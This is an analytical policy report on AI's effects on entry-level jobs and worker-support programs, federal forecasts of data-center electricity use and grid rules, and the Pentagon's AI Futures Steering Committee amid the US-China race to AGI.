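Wu's finding is compatible with the Stanford gap. Suppose one young worker in ten would normally have a highly exposed job, and employment in those jobs is 19 percent lower than it would have been. That affects about 2 percent of young workers. If half of them find other work, unemployment in the age group rises by about one percentage point. That rise could easily go unnoticed among ordinary fluctuations, even though the loss would be serious for the people affected.

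In the Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent over eight months in 2026, based on answers to the same question. The survey measures adoption but does not isolate AI's effect on jobs, since a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated a department. It also counts firms, most of which are small, so the share of workers whose employers use AI is probably higher.

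Even this simple series supports different forecasts. Half of all firms will use AI in a little under five years if adoption keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, but in under three years if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

The evidence so far fits a drop in entry-level hiring in some careers better than a general loss of work. AI is a plausible cause, but nobody has established how much of the drop it explains. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could still be right that there will be more software developers in 2033, even if companies hire fewer beginners for several years.

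### Support that comes after the loss

Most federal help for workers starts when they lose a job. Unemployment insurance replaces part of their wages, for up to 26 weeks in most states, but only if they have a record of recent earnings. Graduates who can't find a job usually have no such record, so the program mostly doesn't cover the group for which researchers have found the clearest sign of harm from AI.

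It is better suited to layoffs, but how well it can handle them depends on how fast they come. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 20 million people in a normal year. If AI eliminated 10 million jobs, it would add about 5 percent a year to that number if the losses were spread evenly over a decade, or 50 percent if they all came in a single year.

Experts disagree about how AI will affect jobs. Keith Sonderling, then deputy secretary of labor, said in February 2026 that AI would mostly change job descriptions and daily tasks, according to MeriTalk's *DOL's Sonderling Touts AI Literacy as Key to Workforce Readiness*. In Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*, Glenn Hubbard, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President George W. Bush, and Luke Pardue of the Aspen Economic Strategy Group argue that earlier transitions took decades and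 this one will probably be much faster.

Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* describes how job losses could come suddenly even if the technology improves steadily. AI companies are under pressure to earn revenue, and a recession would push employers to replace staff with something cheaper. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly all losses of routine jobs in recent decades happened during downturns. A stable labor market during an expansion is therefore weak evidence that AI will displace workers gradually.

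Extended unemployment benefits work better for sudden losses than for slow ones. Under the standard federal trigger, a state's workers can receive extra weeks when at least 5 percent of insured workers are claiming benefits and that share is at least 20 percent above its average at the same time of year in the previous two years. If the share rises from 4.8 to 5.2 to 5.6 percent over three years, the state does not qualify, because 5.6 is only 12 percent above the average of the previous two years. The state would qualify at 5.6 percent if the share had been 4 percent in both earlier years. States can adopt additional triggers. A statewide trigger can also miss heavy losses in one occupation.

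Retraining has a different timing problem, because someone has to predict which jobs will exist when the course ends. If a worker spends two years learning a skill and AI can then do the same work, the worker has lost the time and the money. In the July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration asked the Labor Department to use discretionary funds for "rapid retraining" of displaced workers, HR Dive reported.

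Wage insurance doesn't require that prediction because it pays people who have already found a new job at lower pay. President Obama proposed in 2016 to replace half the lost wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $48,000 a year to $36,000 would lose $24,000 over two years and recover the maximum $10,000. Hubbard and Pardue want to revive and expand the wage insurance in Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program Congress created in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to imports. They think strict eligibility rules kept it small.

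Those rules required workers to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. A similar requirement could be a problem for an AI program, because it is usually harder to prove that AI caused a job loss than that a factory's move abroad did. A program open to anyone who loses a job would cost more, but would not require proof of the cause.

*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) similarly argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses does not justify failing to help workers today. This is convincing for "no-regrets" measures that also help in an ordinary recession, but less so for new taxes on AI or limits on its use at work.

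*Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, from December 2026, is the final report of a task force that the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, ran with the chipmaker Nvidia. Its 19 recommendations cover better labor data, education and worker support, among other subjects, and the task force wants them designed or in effect within 12 to 24 months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026). An average federal rule takes at least twice as long as 24 months. Because Nvidia profits from rapid adoption of AI, any reluctance to slow adoption would be expected, so its support for worker programs is more informative.

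Some organizers are acting without waiting for the federal government. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US, a new bipartisan nonprofit, is starting with more than $500 million for education and training. It plans to work mainly with states and large employers.

### Bills to count AI layoffs

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had created or left unfilled because of it. The count of unfilled jobs would be especially useful, because an employer can shrink its workforce without laying anyone off.

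The bill's weakness is that employers would decide which job cuts were due to AI. Sanders's report cites Amazon, which has laid off 27,000 people since 2022 and has told staff that it expects AI to reduce its corporate workforce. That doesn't show how many of those jobs AI replaced. Amazon also grew very quickly during the pandemic, which may explain some of the layoffs.

Employers may overstate AI's role in layoffs by attributing ordinary cost-cutting to it to impress investors, or understate it by blaming the economy to avoid bad publicity. In 2025 companies cited AI for about 55,000 announced job cuts, less than 5 percent of the total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks such announcements. New York added a checkbox for automation to its mandatory layoff notices in March 2025, and early reviews of the notices found that no company had ticked it.

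Mandatory reports would be more useful if the department compared them with payroll records to check whether firms that reported AI layoffs employed fewer people in occupations exposed to AI. The 2024 Senate roadmap included support for a bill under which the Bureau of Labor Statistics would do the tracking. This approach would rely less on employers' explanations but would probably take longer to produce results.

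### The Labor Department and the White House task force

Sonderling, who has since become acting secretary of labor, has accepted responsibility for the problem. If AI displaces workers, he said in February, "that's back on the Department of Labor". He wants apprenticeships and other department-funded programs to teach basic AI skills. This may help people whose jobs change, but it does little for those who lose their jobs.

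The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* is meant to improve the evidence by combining public and private data on the demand for jobs and skills, AI adoption and productivity. Forty-one organizations have promised to share data or insights, including LinkedIn, Indeed, Walmart, Microsoft and OpenAI. Data from job sites can show a fall in advertised positions months before it affects unemployment. But the partners join voluntarily, and several sell AI, so their data may not represent the whole economy. ADP, whose records made the Stanford study possible, is not a partner.

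In October 2026 the new White House AI task force gave the Labor Department a further role. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, reports on AI's effects on workers and the economy will go to the department. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, directs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, but his committee's stated subject is critical infrastructure, not employment.

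The task force has until February 12, 2027, which is 120 days from October 15. It has commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the study's three areas, which do not include job loss: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of AI models.

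## Federal forecasts of data-center electricity use

Federal forecasts of AI trends are easiest to check when they concern electricity demand. Since 2016, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, has made three forecasts of how much electricity American data centers would use in particular years. Data centers house the computers that run websites, business software and, increasingly, AI models. The forecasts are in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 95,000 American homes use in a year.

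### The record so far

In its 2016 report, the laboratory estimated that data centers had used 70 TWh in 2014, or 1.8 percent of the country's electricity. Their electricity use grew by nearly 90 percent between 2000 and 2005 but by only 4 percent between 2010 and 2014, and the laboratory expected it to grow another 4 percent by 2020.

In the Energy Act of 2020, Congress called for an update, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory responded with its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024). The report forecasts that data centers will use 6.7 to 12 percent of the nation's electricity in 2028, up from 4.4 percent in 2023 (Berkeley Lab, 2025). The newest forecast is in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026).

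| Published | Latest estimate of past use | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 70 TWh in 2014 | About 73 TWh in 2020 |
| December 2024 | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 |
| June 2026 | 192 TWh in 2024 | 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521 to 843) |

The 2016 forecast was much too low. Outside estimates put data-center electricity use at 60 to 80 TWh around 2017. If use then grew at a constant rate to 176 TWh in 2023, it reached about 103 to 119 TWh in 2020, or 40 to 60 percent more than the laboratory had forecast. The starting point was also uncertain. In 2024 the laboratory lowered its estimate for 2014 from 70 to 58 TWh, a revision four times as large as the growth it had forecast between 2014 and 2020.

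It is too early to judge how accurate the 2024 forecast was. Estimated use in 2024 was at the low end of the forecast range for that year, and the laboratory's new central estimate for 2028 is near the middle of the old range. However, the figures for past years come from the same model, with better data on how many machines companies bought, rather than from meter readings, so checking a forecast against them partly means comparing the model with itself. Independent estimates of 150 to 200 TWh for 2023 support the laboratory's figure for that year.

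### From chips to terawatt-hours

The laboratory builds its estimate from the number of machines in use:

1. Count the servers. Take last year's number, add new shipments and subtract the machines that companies retire. For AI servers, the researchers start with market data on chip shipments and divide by the number of chips in each server. They assume that an AI server lasts five years.
2. Estimate the average power of each server: (working power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization)). Utilization is the server's average computing activity over a year as a share of its maximum.
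3. Multiply the number of servers by their average power and by the 8,760 hours in a year. Then add storage and networking equipment.
4. Multiply by the power usage effectiveness, which is the energy a whole building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The difference is mostly cooling. The ratio is about 1.14 for buildings with AI equipment.

Suppose companies install 800,000 AI chips, eight to a server, for a total of 100,000 servers. Each server has a maximum rated power of 10 kilowatts (kW) but draws 8 kW when working and 2 kW when idle. If it works 20 percent of the time, its average power is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 kW. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the servers use 100,000 × 3.2 × 8,760 = 2.8 billion kilowatt-hours, or 2.8 terawatt-hours (TWh). Multiplying by 1.14 for cooling and other overhead gives 3.2 TWh a year. If the same servers trained models and worked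 80 percent of the time, the total would be 6.8 TWh.

### The assumption that failed after 2016

Berkeley Lab (2016) assumed that efficiency gains would continue to offset the growth in computing, as they had for several years. It expected the number of servers to rise by 40 percent between 2010 and 2020 with little effect on electricity use. Koomey, who co-wrote the Berkeley Lab report, wrote in *Surprise!* that nearly all the growth in server shipments since 2010 had gone to very large data centers, which keep their machines busier and therefore need fewer of them.

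That pattern ended as data centers' power demand more than doubled between 2017 and 2023, largely because of AI servers. An eight-chip AI server will draw more than 4 kW on average in 2026, even though it is idle much of the time. Some of the earlier energy savings were also hard to repeat, because a company can move its computing from an inefficient server room to an efficient data center only once.

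The researchers had extrapolated a real trend from good data, but a new kind of machine changed that trend. Better measurements of 2014 servers would not have prevented the forecasting error.

### What the current range depends on

In the 2026 update, Smith and colleagues changed a few assumptions one at a time and then combined the extremes.

| Assumption changed | Use in 2030 | Difference from central case |
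|---|---|---|
| None (central case) | 649 TWh | |
| 15 percent fewer AI chips | 578 TWh | −10.8 percent |
| 15 percent more custom AI chips | 664 TWh | +2.4 percent |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9.1 percent |
| Higher idle power and utilization when running AI models | 782 TWh | +20.6 percent |
| All low values together | 521 TWh | −19.6 percent |
| All high values together | 843 TWh | +29.9 percent |

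The biggest uncertainty is the utilization of servers that answer users' requests and how much power they draw when idle. This alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the central case and the top of the range. In the example above, the servers use half of their electricity while idle. With no added chips, raising both idle power and utilization from 20 to 30 percent increases average power by 41 percent, from 3.2 to 4.5 kW.

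The evidence for the idle-power and utilization figures is thin. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory support idle power of 20 percent of the rated maximum. Some industry experts told the researchers it could be 50 percent in commercial AI data centers, where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly to users, but a hardware architect at a chipmaker confirmed the lower figure. For utilization, the researchers assumed 40 percent in 2024 and now assume 20 percent by 2030, also on experts' advice and without measurements to verify it.

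The high scenario assumes idle power of at most 30 percent. If the experts who suggested 50 percent are right about most AI servers, even 843 TWh could be too low. The range also leaves out technical breakthroughs, supply problems and shortages of grid power, so actual use could fall outside it.

Forecasts of chip shipments are another weak point. Recent market forecasts of shipments in 2030 are up to 50 percent lower than earlier ones, although expected revenue has risen because manufacturers are selling fewer, more powerful chips. In early 2025, the International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method to forecast about 430 TWh for 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference from their own figure of 649 TWh mainly to different assumptions about shipments.

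### Why planners act on these forecasts

Power companies can use an electricity forecast directly because it is in the same units as the electricity they have to supply. Developers can count training compute just as precisely, but compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Before officials can decide how to respond to a capability forecast, they have to work out what a higher test score means for fraud, jobs or weapons.

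Electricity is also heavily regulated. Utilities plan for future demand, and state commissions decide which costs utilities may recover from customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order regional grid operators to change unfair or inadequate rules. A forecast of electricity demand therefore reaches people who already have the authority, staff and money to respond, whereas a forecast of artificial general intelligence reaches no comparable institution.

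Planners must decide on new power plants well before the electricity is needed, because plants take too long to build in response to a heat wave. Even before construction, connecting a new plant takes 375 days of procedure in the best case and about two years or more in the worst, a FERC official said in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026).

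The forecasts are also most reliable over about the period that planners need. Smith (2025) explains in a conference presentation, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, that forecasts for three or four years ahead can use chip orders and buildings already under construction. But longer forecasts are much more speculative, especially for a particular place, which is a problem for power lines and plants that have to pay for themselves over decades.

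### Demand that may not arrive

A utility risks blackouts if it prepares for too little demand, but if it prepares for too much, someone has to pay for the unused capacity. Suppose a utility's new plants and lines cost $1 billion a year, and it expects data centers to pay $800 million of that. If half of the data centers are never built, the rest pay only $400 million, and the other customers' share triples from $200 million to $600 million.

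Requests for grid connections are a poor guide to future demand. In Texas, large users have requested 474 gigawatts (GW), about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to TPR's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). That is more than five times the state's record demand. Smith and colleagues estimate that all American data centers will need about 148 GW of connection capacity in 2030, assuming that they use half of it on average. Data centers have requested almost three times that much in Texas alone. Some of those projects may be planned for after 2030, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

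A developer can request power at several sites for a project it will build only once. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). A 2025 Texas law makes applicants disclose duplicate requests within the state, prove that they control a site and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need.

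Federal and industry forecasts also differ on how much of the growth in demand comes from data centers. Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers will account for a third of the growth in electricity use by 2030, if NERC, the national reliability organization, counts data centers as they do. The Energy Department predicted half, according to MeriTalk's *White House Expands Pledge to Protect Consumers From AI Data Center Growth*. NERC forecasts that summer peak demand will grow by 224 GW in ten years, and the FERC official attributed most of that growth to data centers. These figures cover different periods, and peak demand differs from yearly use. Still, some utilities may be planning for data centers that will never get enough chips to fill them.

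There is also a risk of a shortage. PJM, the largest American grid operator, fell 6,600 megawatts short of its reliability requirement in its auction for 2027/28, according to Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026). Planners could therefore build too much in one region and too little in another.

### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators to stop connecting new data centers to the main state grid until they had audited every project. Data centers that generate all their own power did not have to wait. Developers had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, and expected power and water use. ERCOT, the grid operator, postponed its first study of how much power it could allocate to each project in a group.

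The order gave the state much better information. *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* (Jacobs) reports that only 28 of 377 companies had answered an earlier survey on power and water use. Once grid access depended on responding, 95 percent of the projects in the audit did, KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported on December 3. The public may learn much less, because only six of more than 400 projects had said they were open to publishing their individual answers. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present it a week later.

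State regulators have also drafted a rule under which a developer that withdraws a large project would first pay the utility's costs and then lose 80 percent of its remaining deposit, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The rule, which regulators may soften, would discourage speculative requests to connect to the grid, but it could also keep a developer from abandoning a bad project early.

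The state's environmental agency, which had separately paused permits for data centers in September, resumed its reviews in November. Abbott lost re-election that month. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to impose her own moratorium when she takes office in January.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The White House has tried to use a voluntary agreement to settle who pays to power data centers. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to build, bring or buy enough new generation for their data centers and to cover the necessary grid upgrades. They also agreed to pay for the power and equipment "whether they use the electricity or not", according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*.

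That last promise addresses the risk of overbuilding. In the billion-dollar example, the companies would still owe the full $800 million if half their data centers never opened. But the pledge has no penalties, no required audits and no agreed method for calculating a company's fair share. Customers are therefore protected only where a utility writes the promise into a contract or a regulator builds it into electricity rates.

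On July 23 more than 200 others joined the pledge, including 23 governors, 29 data-center developers and more than 150 electricity sellers. The White House says the pledge now covers 80 percent of the power delivered to homes and businesses. That figure is the share of electricity the signatories deliver, and it doesn't measure how much of data centers' costs they have shifted away from households.

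The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* lists savings from utility agreements in several states, such as $1.7 billion in Georgia. These agreements may be good for customers, but the list cannot show whether they resulted from the pledge. Engadget's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* cites an estimate that Americans would spend about 10.5 percent more on electricity that summer than a year earlier. The estimate does not isolate data centers, so it is not evidence that the pledge failed.

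### Federal rules for grid connections

FERC can go further than a pledge, but its authority is limited. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked it to consider rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts to the interstate grid, according to Power Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). On June 18, 2026, FERC instead told six regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or propose better ones. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was not among them because its grid is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction.

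FERC asked for clearer studies of large-load requests, protection for other customers from upgrade costs, and services for users willing to cut demand when the grid is strained. It also asked for rules on data centers next to power plants and for coordinated studies of the two. The six regional grid operators have since proposed rules that differ on costs and on whether a project must bring its own power supply, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

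States still control retail electricity service and the location of data centers. In October FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large users that had not brought new generation to match their demand. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC found the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. The decision makes it harder for a grid operator to give households priority over data centers in a shortage.

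In November PJM proposed to study large users and new power plants together in a single 12-month process, which it says would be twice as fast as the current one. It expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). If FERC approves the plan and PJM keeps to its schedule, the first results will arrive in late 2028, three years after the Energy Department's request. The laboratory's central forecast is that data centers will by then use about twice as much electricity as in 2025.

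## The Pentagon committee on artificial general intelligence

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which senior officials would prepare for AI more advanced than any existing system. A year earlier, a congressional commission had proposed something much more ambitious, a national program to build AGI before China does.

### The proposal for a new Manhattan Project

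Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security, according to the commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). Its report of November 19, 2024, contained 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, MeriTalk reported. The commission did not propose a budget for the program.

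The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". By this definition, a system that beat every expert at cyberattacks and weapons design but lacked one ordinary skill would not be AGI. Such a system could still upset the military balance, so the most dangerous part of a race to AGI might come well before anyone achieves AGI.

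The evidence for urgency was thin. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission described the United States and China as "neck and neck", with the lead depending on the technology. This claim about competition in many fields does not show that China had a crash program for AGI, which would be the strongest reason to start an American one.

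The Manhattan Project is also an awkward model because private companies already pay for most AI development. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee in May 2026, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that companies had spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. He concluded that the military should use commercial AI instead of competing with it.

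AGI was no longer at the top of the commission's list in November 2025, when the first recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commission also asked for a large initiative on quantum technology and mentioned AI alongside quantum as a source of lasting advantage, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

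*Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper by the commission's researchers, argues that China's freely available AI models and its manufacturing strength reinforce each other, because cheap models spread through factories, logistics networks and robots and generate real-world data. If this is right, a country could build the best model first and still fall behind in using AI.

### Whether a race would make the country safer

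Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president who helped the Pentagon establish its AI office, objects to strategies that pursue a single goal. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), he says a program modeled on the Manhattan Project makes sense if the only aim is to stay ahead, but it might provoke China to race too and make the world less stable. A moratorium could prevent an uncontrollable system at home, but China could move ahead in the meantime.

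A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the United States has a 60 percent chance of building AGI first, and there is a 10 percent chance that the first AGI causes a disaster, whoever builds it. An American crash program raises the chance of being first to 80 percent, but haste raises the chance of disaster to 20 percent. Let a safe American victory be worth 1, a disaster 0, and a safe Chinese victory v. The expected values are:

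- without the crash program: 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4v)
- with the crash program: 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2v)

The crash program is better only if v is below 0.5, that is, if one considers a safe Chinese victory less than half as good as a safe American one. But if China responds with its own program and the American chance of winning falls back to 60 percent, the United States will have accepted a greater risk of disaster for no gain.

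Supporters of a race can reply that China may hurry whatever Washington does, so American restraint would lower the US chance of winning without making the world much safer. This is a good argument if China is hurrying, but showing that requires better evidence about Chinese intentions than the commission's comparison of the two countries.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raise another objection in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that a country about to lose the race would sabotage the leader, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centers. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it could deter attempts at AI dominance, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. Schmidt isn't a natural opponent of rivalry, since the national commission on AI that he chaired from 2018 to 2021 urged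 the United States to compete harder with China.

The analogy with nuclear weapons has weaknesses. A government can tell when a rival has launched a missile, but it may not know how close a rival's laboratory is to a decisive AI system, so it could attack too early or too late. A developer could also spread its work over several sites, so sabotage might only delay the work.

According to Stanley, Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early 2026. The attacks were retaliation in a war that had already begun, so they show that data centers are vulnerable but not that a country would start a war to stop AGI.

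### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. The plan addresses several future risks, mainly misuse. It directs CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to evaluate leading models for their potential to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also acknowledges that even developers poorly understand how their models work, and it supports research on interpreting and controlling them.

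The plan does not forecast when AGI might arrive or set out what the government should do as it approaches. It includes no threshold for a federal response to AI that improves itself or escapes control, although the research it supports could help with both. It treats the race mainly as something to win and includes little about the danger Mitre describes, of two rivals pushing each other to take more risks.

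### From Rounds's bill to Section 1535

Eight days after the White House published the plan, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota introduced a bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI. The Senate Armed Services Committee included the idea as Section 1626 of its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, according to Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*. The final text also draws on Section 235 of the House version, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that worked on both provisions. The final provision became law on December 18, 2025, as Section 1535 of the NDAA.

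The table compares Rounds (2025), in *S. 2604*, with the enacted text, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025).

| Subject | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Systems covered | AGI | AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" | None |
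| Risk | Ethical and policy guardrails, as part of a strategy for adoption | The same, plus a policy on evaluation and risk, and ways for people to override AI |
| Money | Resources needed, including purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad resource requirements |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least once every three months |

Rounds wanted the committee to consider ways to finance AGI, which would have brought its work somewhat closer to the commission's proposal. Congress dropped those financing ideas, put more emphasis on governance, and kept Rounds's deadlines.

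Congress also dropped his definition of AGI (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). That definition was easier to meet than the commission's because it covered only "most" cognitive tasks and required only the "potential" to match people. By 2026, some experts would have said that existing systems met it.

The missing definition may do little harm, because the committee's first duty covers any AI "more advanced than any existing" system. Officials therefore cannot postpone that work by arguing that AGI is far away. But it is unclear whether "existing" means when the law took effect or when the committee does its work. If it means when the law took effect, the policy should already cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released nine months later; otherwise, the policy always concerns the next generation of systems.

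### Members and duties

Congress named 13 officials as members. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The others are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau; the four under secretaries who handle acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget; and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary of defense can add people from elsewhere in the department and from centers that work on defense innovation.

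The list does not include the under secretary for policy, who helps decide whether the military may develop and use autonomous weapons. It also leaves out the State Department, which would negotiate any agreement with China, and the Commerce Department, which has most of the government's experience in testing commercial models. The committee can consult them, but Congress did not require it to.

The committee has six duties:

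1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than existing systems, and for reducing its risks.
2. Analyze where AI models and related technologies are heading "across multiple time horizons". This includes AI agents, new chips, brain-inspired computing and the infrastructure that future systems will need.
3. Assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
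4. Study how putting advanced AI into military networks would affect operations, training and commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for adoption and oversight, with measurable goals and resource needs. It has to cover human decision-making, "to the extent practical", and people's ability to override AI.
6. Analyze the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop defenses.

The override requirement already matters for current systems. Stanley told the House that AI had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and had turned "days into seconds" in targeting. He also said in the same statement that the time needed to coordinate targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures may describe different steps, but a person can review a target far more carefully in hours than in seconds.

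The secretary had to establish the committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and must also publish the unclassified part. The committee closes on December 31, 2027, probably before AGI would arrive under most of the forecasts described earlier.

Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. They estimate that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They fear that its busy members will send subordinates, who may write an acceptable report but leave the difficult decisions for later. But they note that the Pentagon has used such committees successfully to speed up its work on software and autonomous systems.

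In the same law, Congress acted more directly on an issue that required no forecast. It barred the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with exceptions for purposes such as research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

### Who gets there first

A civilian agency forecasting AGI mainly needs to know when it will arrive and what could go wrong, but a defense ministry also needs to know who will have it first, how large their lead will be, and whether it will last. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana sent the defense secretary a list of such questions for the committee. His office published the list in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026).

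Banks asked for an estimate of the gap between American and Chinese AI and what information would make that estimate more precise. He also asked how well officials can predict, before Chinese models are released, what they will do. Public benchmarks help only with models that outsiders can test, so much of this work requires intelligence on companies, scientists and computing power.

Officials may be able to forecast the order of arrival even if they cannot forecast the date. Suppose analysts expect the United States to reach AGI six months before China, and their uncertainty about each country's date has a standard deviation σ of 12 months. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two forecasts, then:

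standard deviation of the gap = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

If the errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the gap is 17 months, and the United States has a 64 percent chance of being first (assuming a normal distribution). But both countries depend on many of the same research ideas, so a technical obstacle would probably delay both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the gap falls to about five months and the United States' chance of being first rises to 87 percent.

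A six-month lead matters little if progress is steady and the other country soon catches up, but it could matter enormously if AI begins to speed up AI research. A country working ten times as fast could make five years of progress in those six months. Banks therefore asked whether this acceleration could give one side a lasting lead and how the Pentagon would notice that China was close to starting it. The leader might still lose its advantage if the follower steals its work or learns from what it publishes.

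Banks also wanted to know how China might sabotage American AI development and how Washington could detect secret data centers. Possible signs include power use, cooling and chip shipments. Detection matters because neither an agreement to limit AI nor a threat of sabotage works well if a country can hide its most advanced system.

Overestimating and underestimating a rival can both do harm. In the late 1950s many American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, but satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead. Banks writes that DeepSeek's progress in 2025 surprised much of the national security community. A forecast of a rival's success can also change the outcome, because a government that believes it is losing may cut safety testing to catch up.

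### Whether the committee has met

It is unclear whether the committee exists. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and his co-authors had found no public sign that the Pentagon had established it or that it had met. The law does not require an announcement, so the lack of one does not prove that the Pentagon missed the April deadline.

Banks had asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, by early May. On May 14 Stanley, who is a member of the committee by law, described the Pentagon's AI work to the House subcommittee at length without mentioning the committee or AGI. This is weak evidence that the committee was inactive, but it suggests that AGI was not among the priorities he wanted to present to Congress. The report due in January will be better evidence of whether the committee has been active.

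The Pentagon's January strategy favors speed. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, calls the move to military AI "a race" and writes, in a line Kraus quotes, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That judgment may be right for software that sorts maintenance records. Whether it holds for systems close to AGI is among the questions Congress asked the committee to study, but the committee's members work for the secretary, who has already taken a position on it.

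On September 23, Stanley rejected calls for a slowdown, which he compared to unilateral disarmament, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He also said the American technology industry was ahead and would stay ahead. If so, the United States has more room for caution than it would if it were level with China, as the commission described the two countries in 2024. A large lead makes it less likely that a few extra months of testing would let China win.

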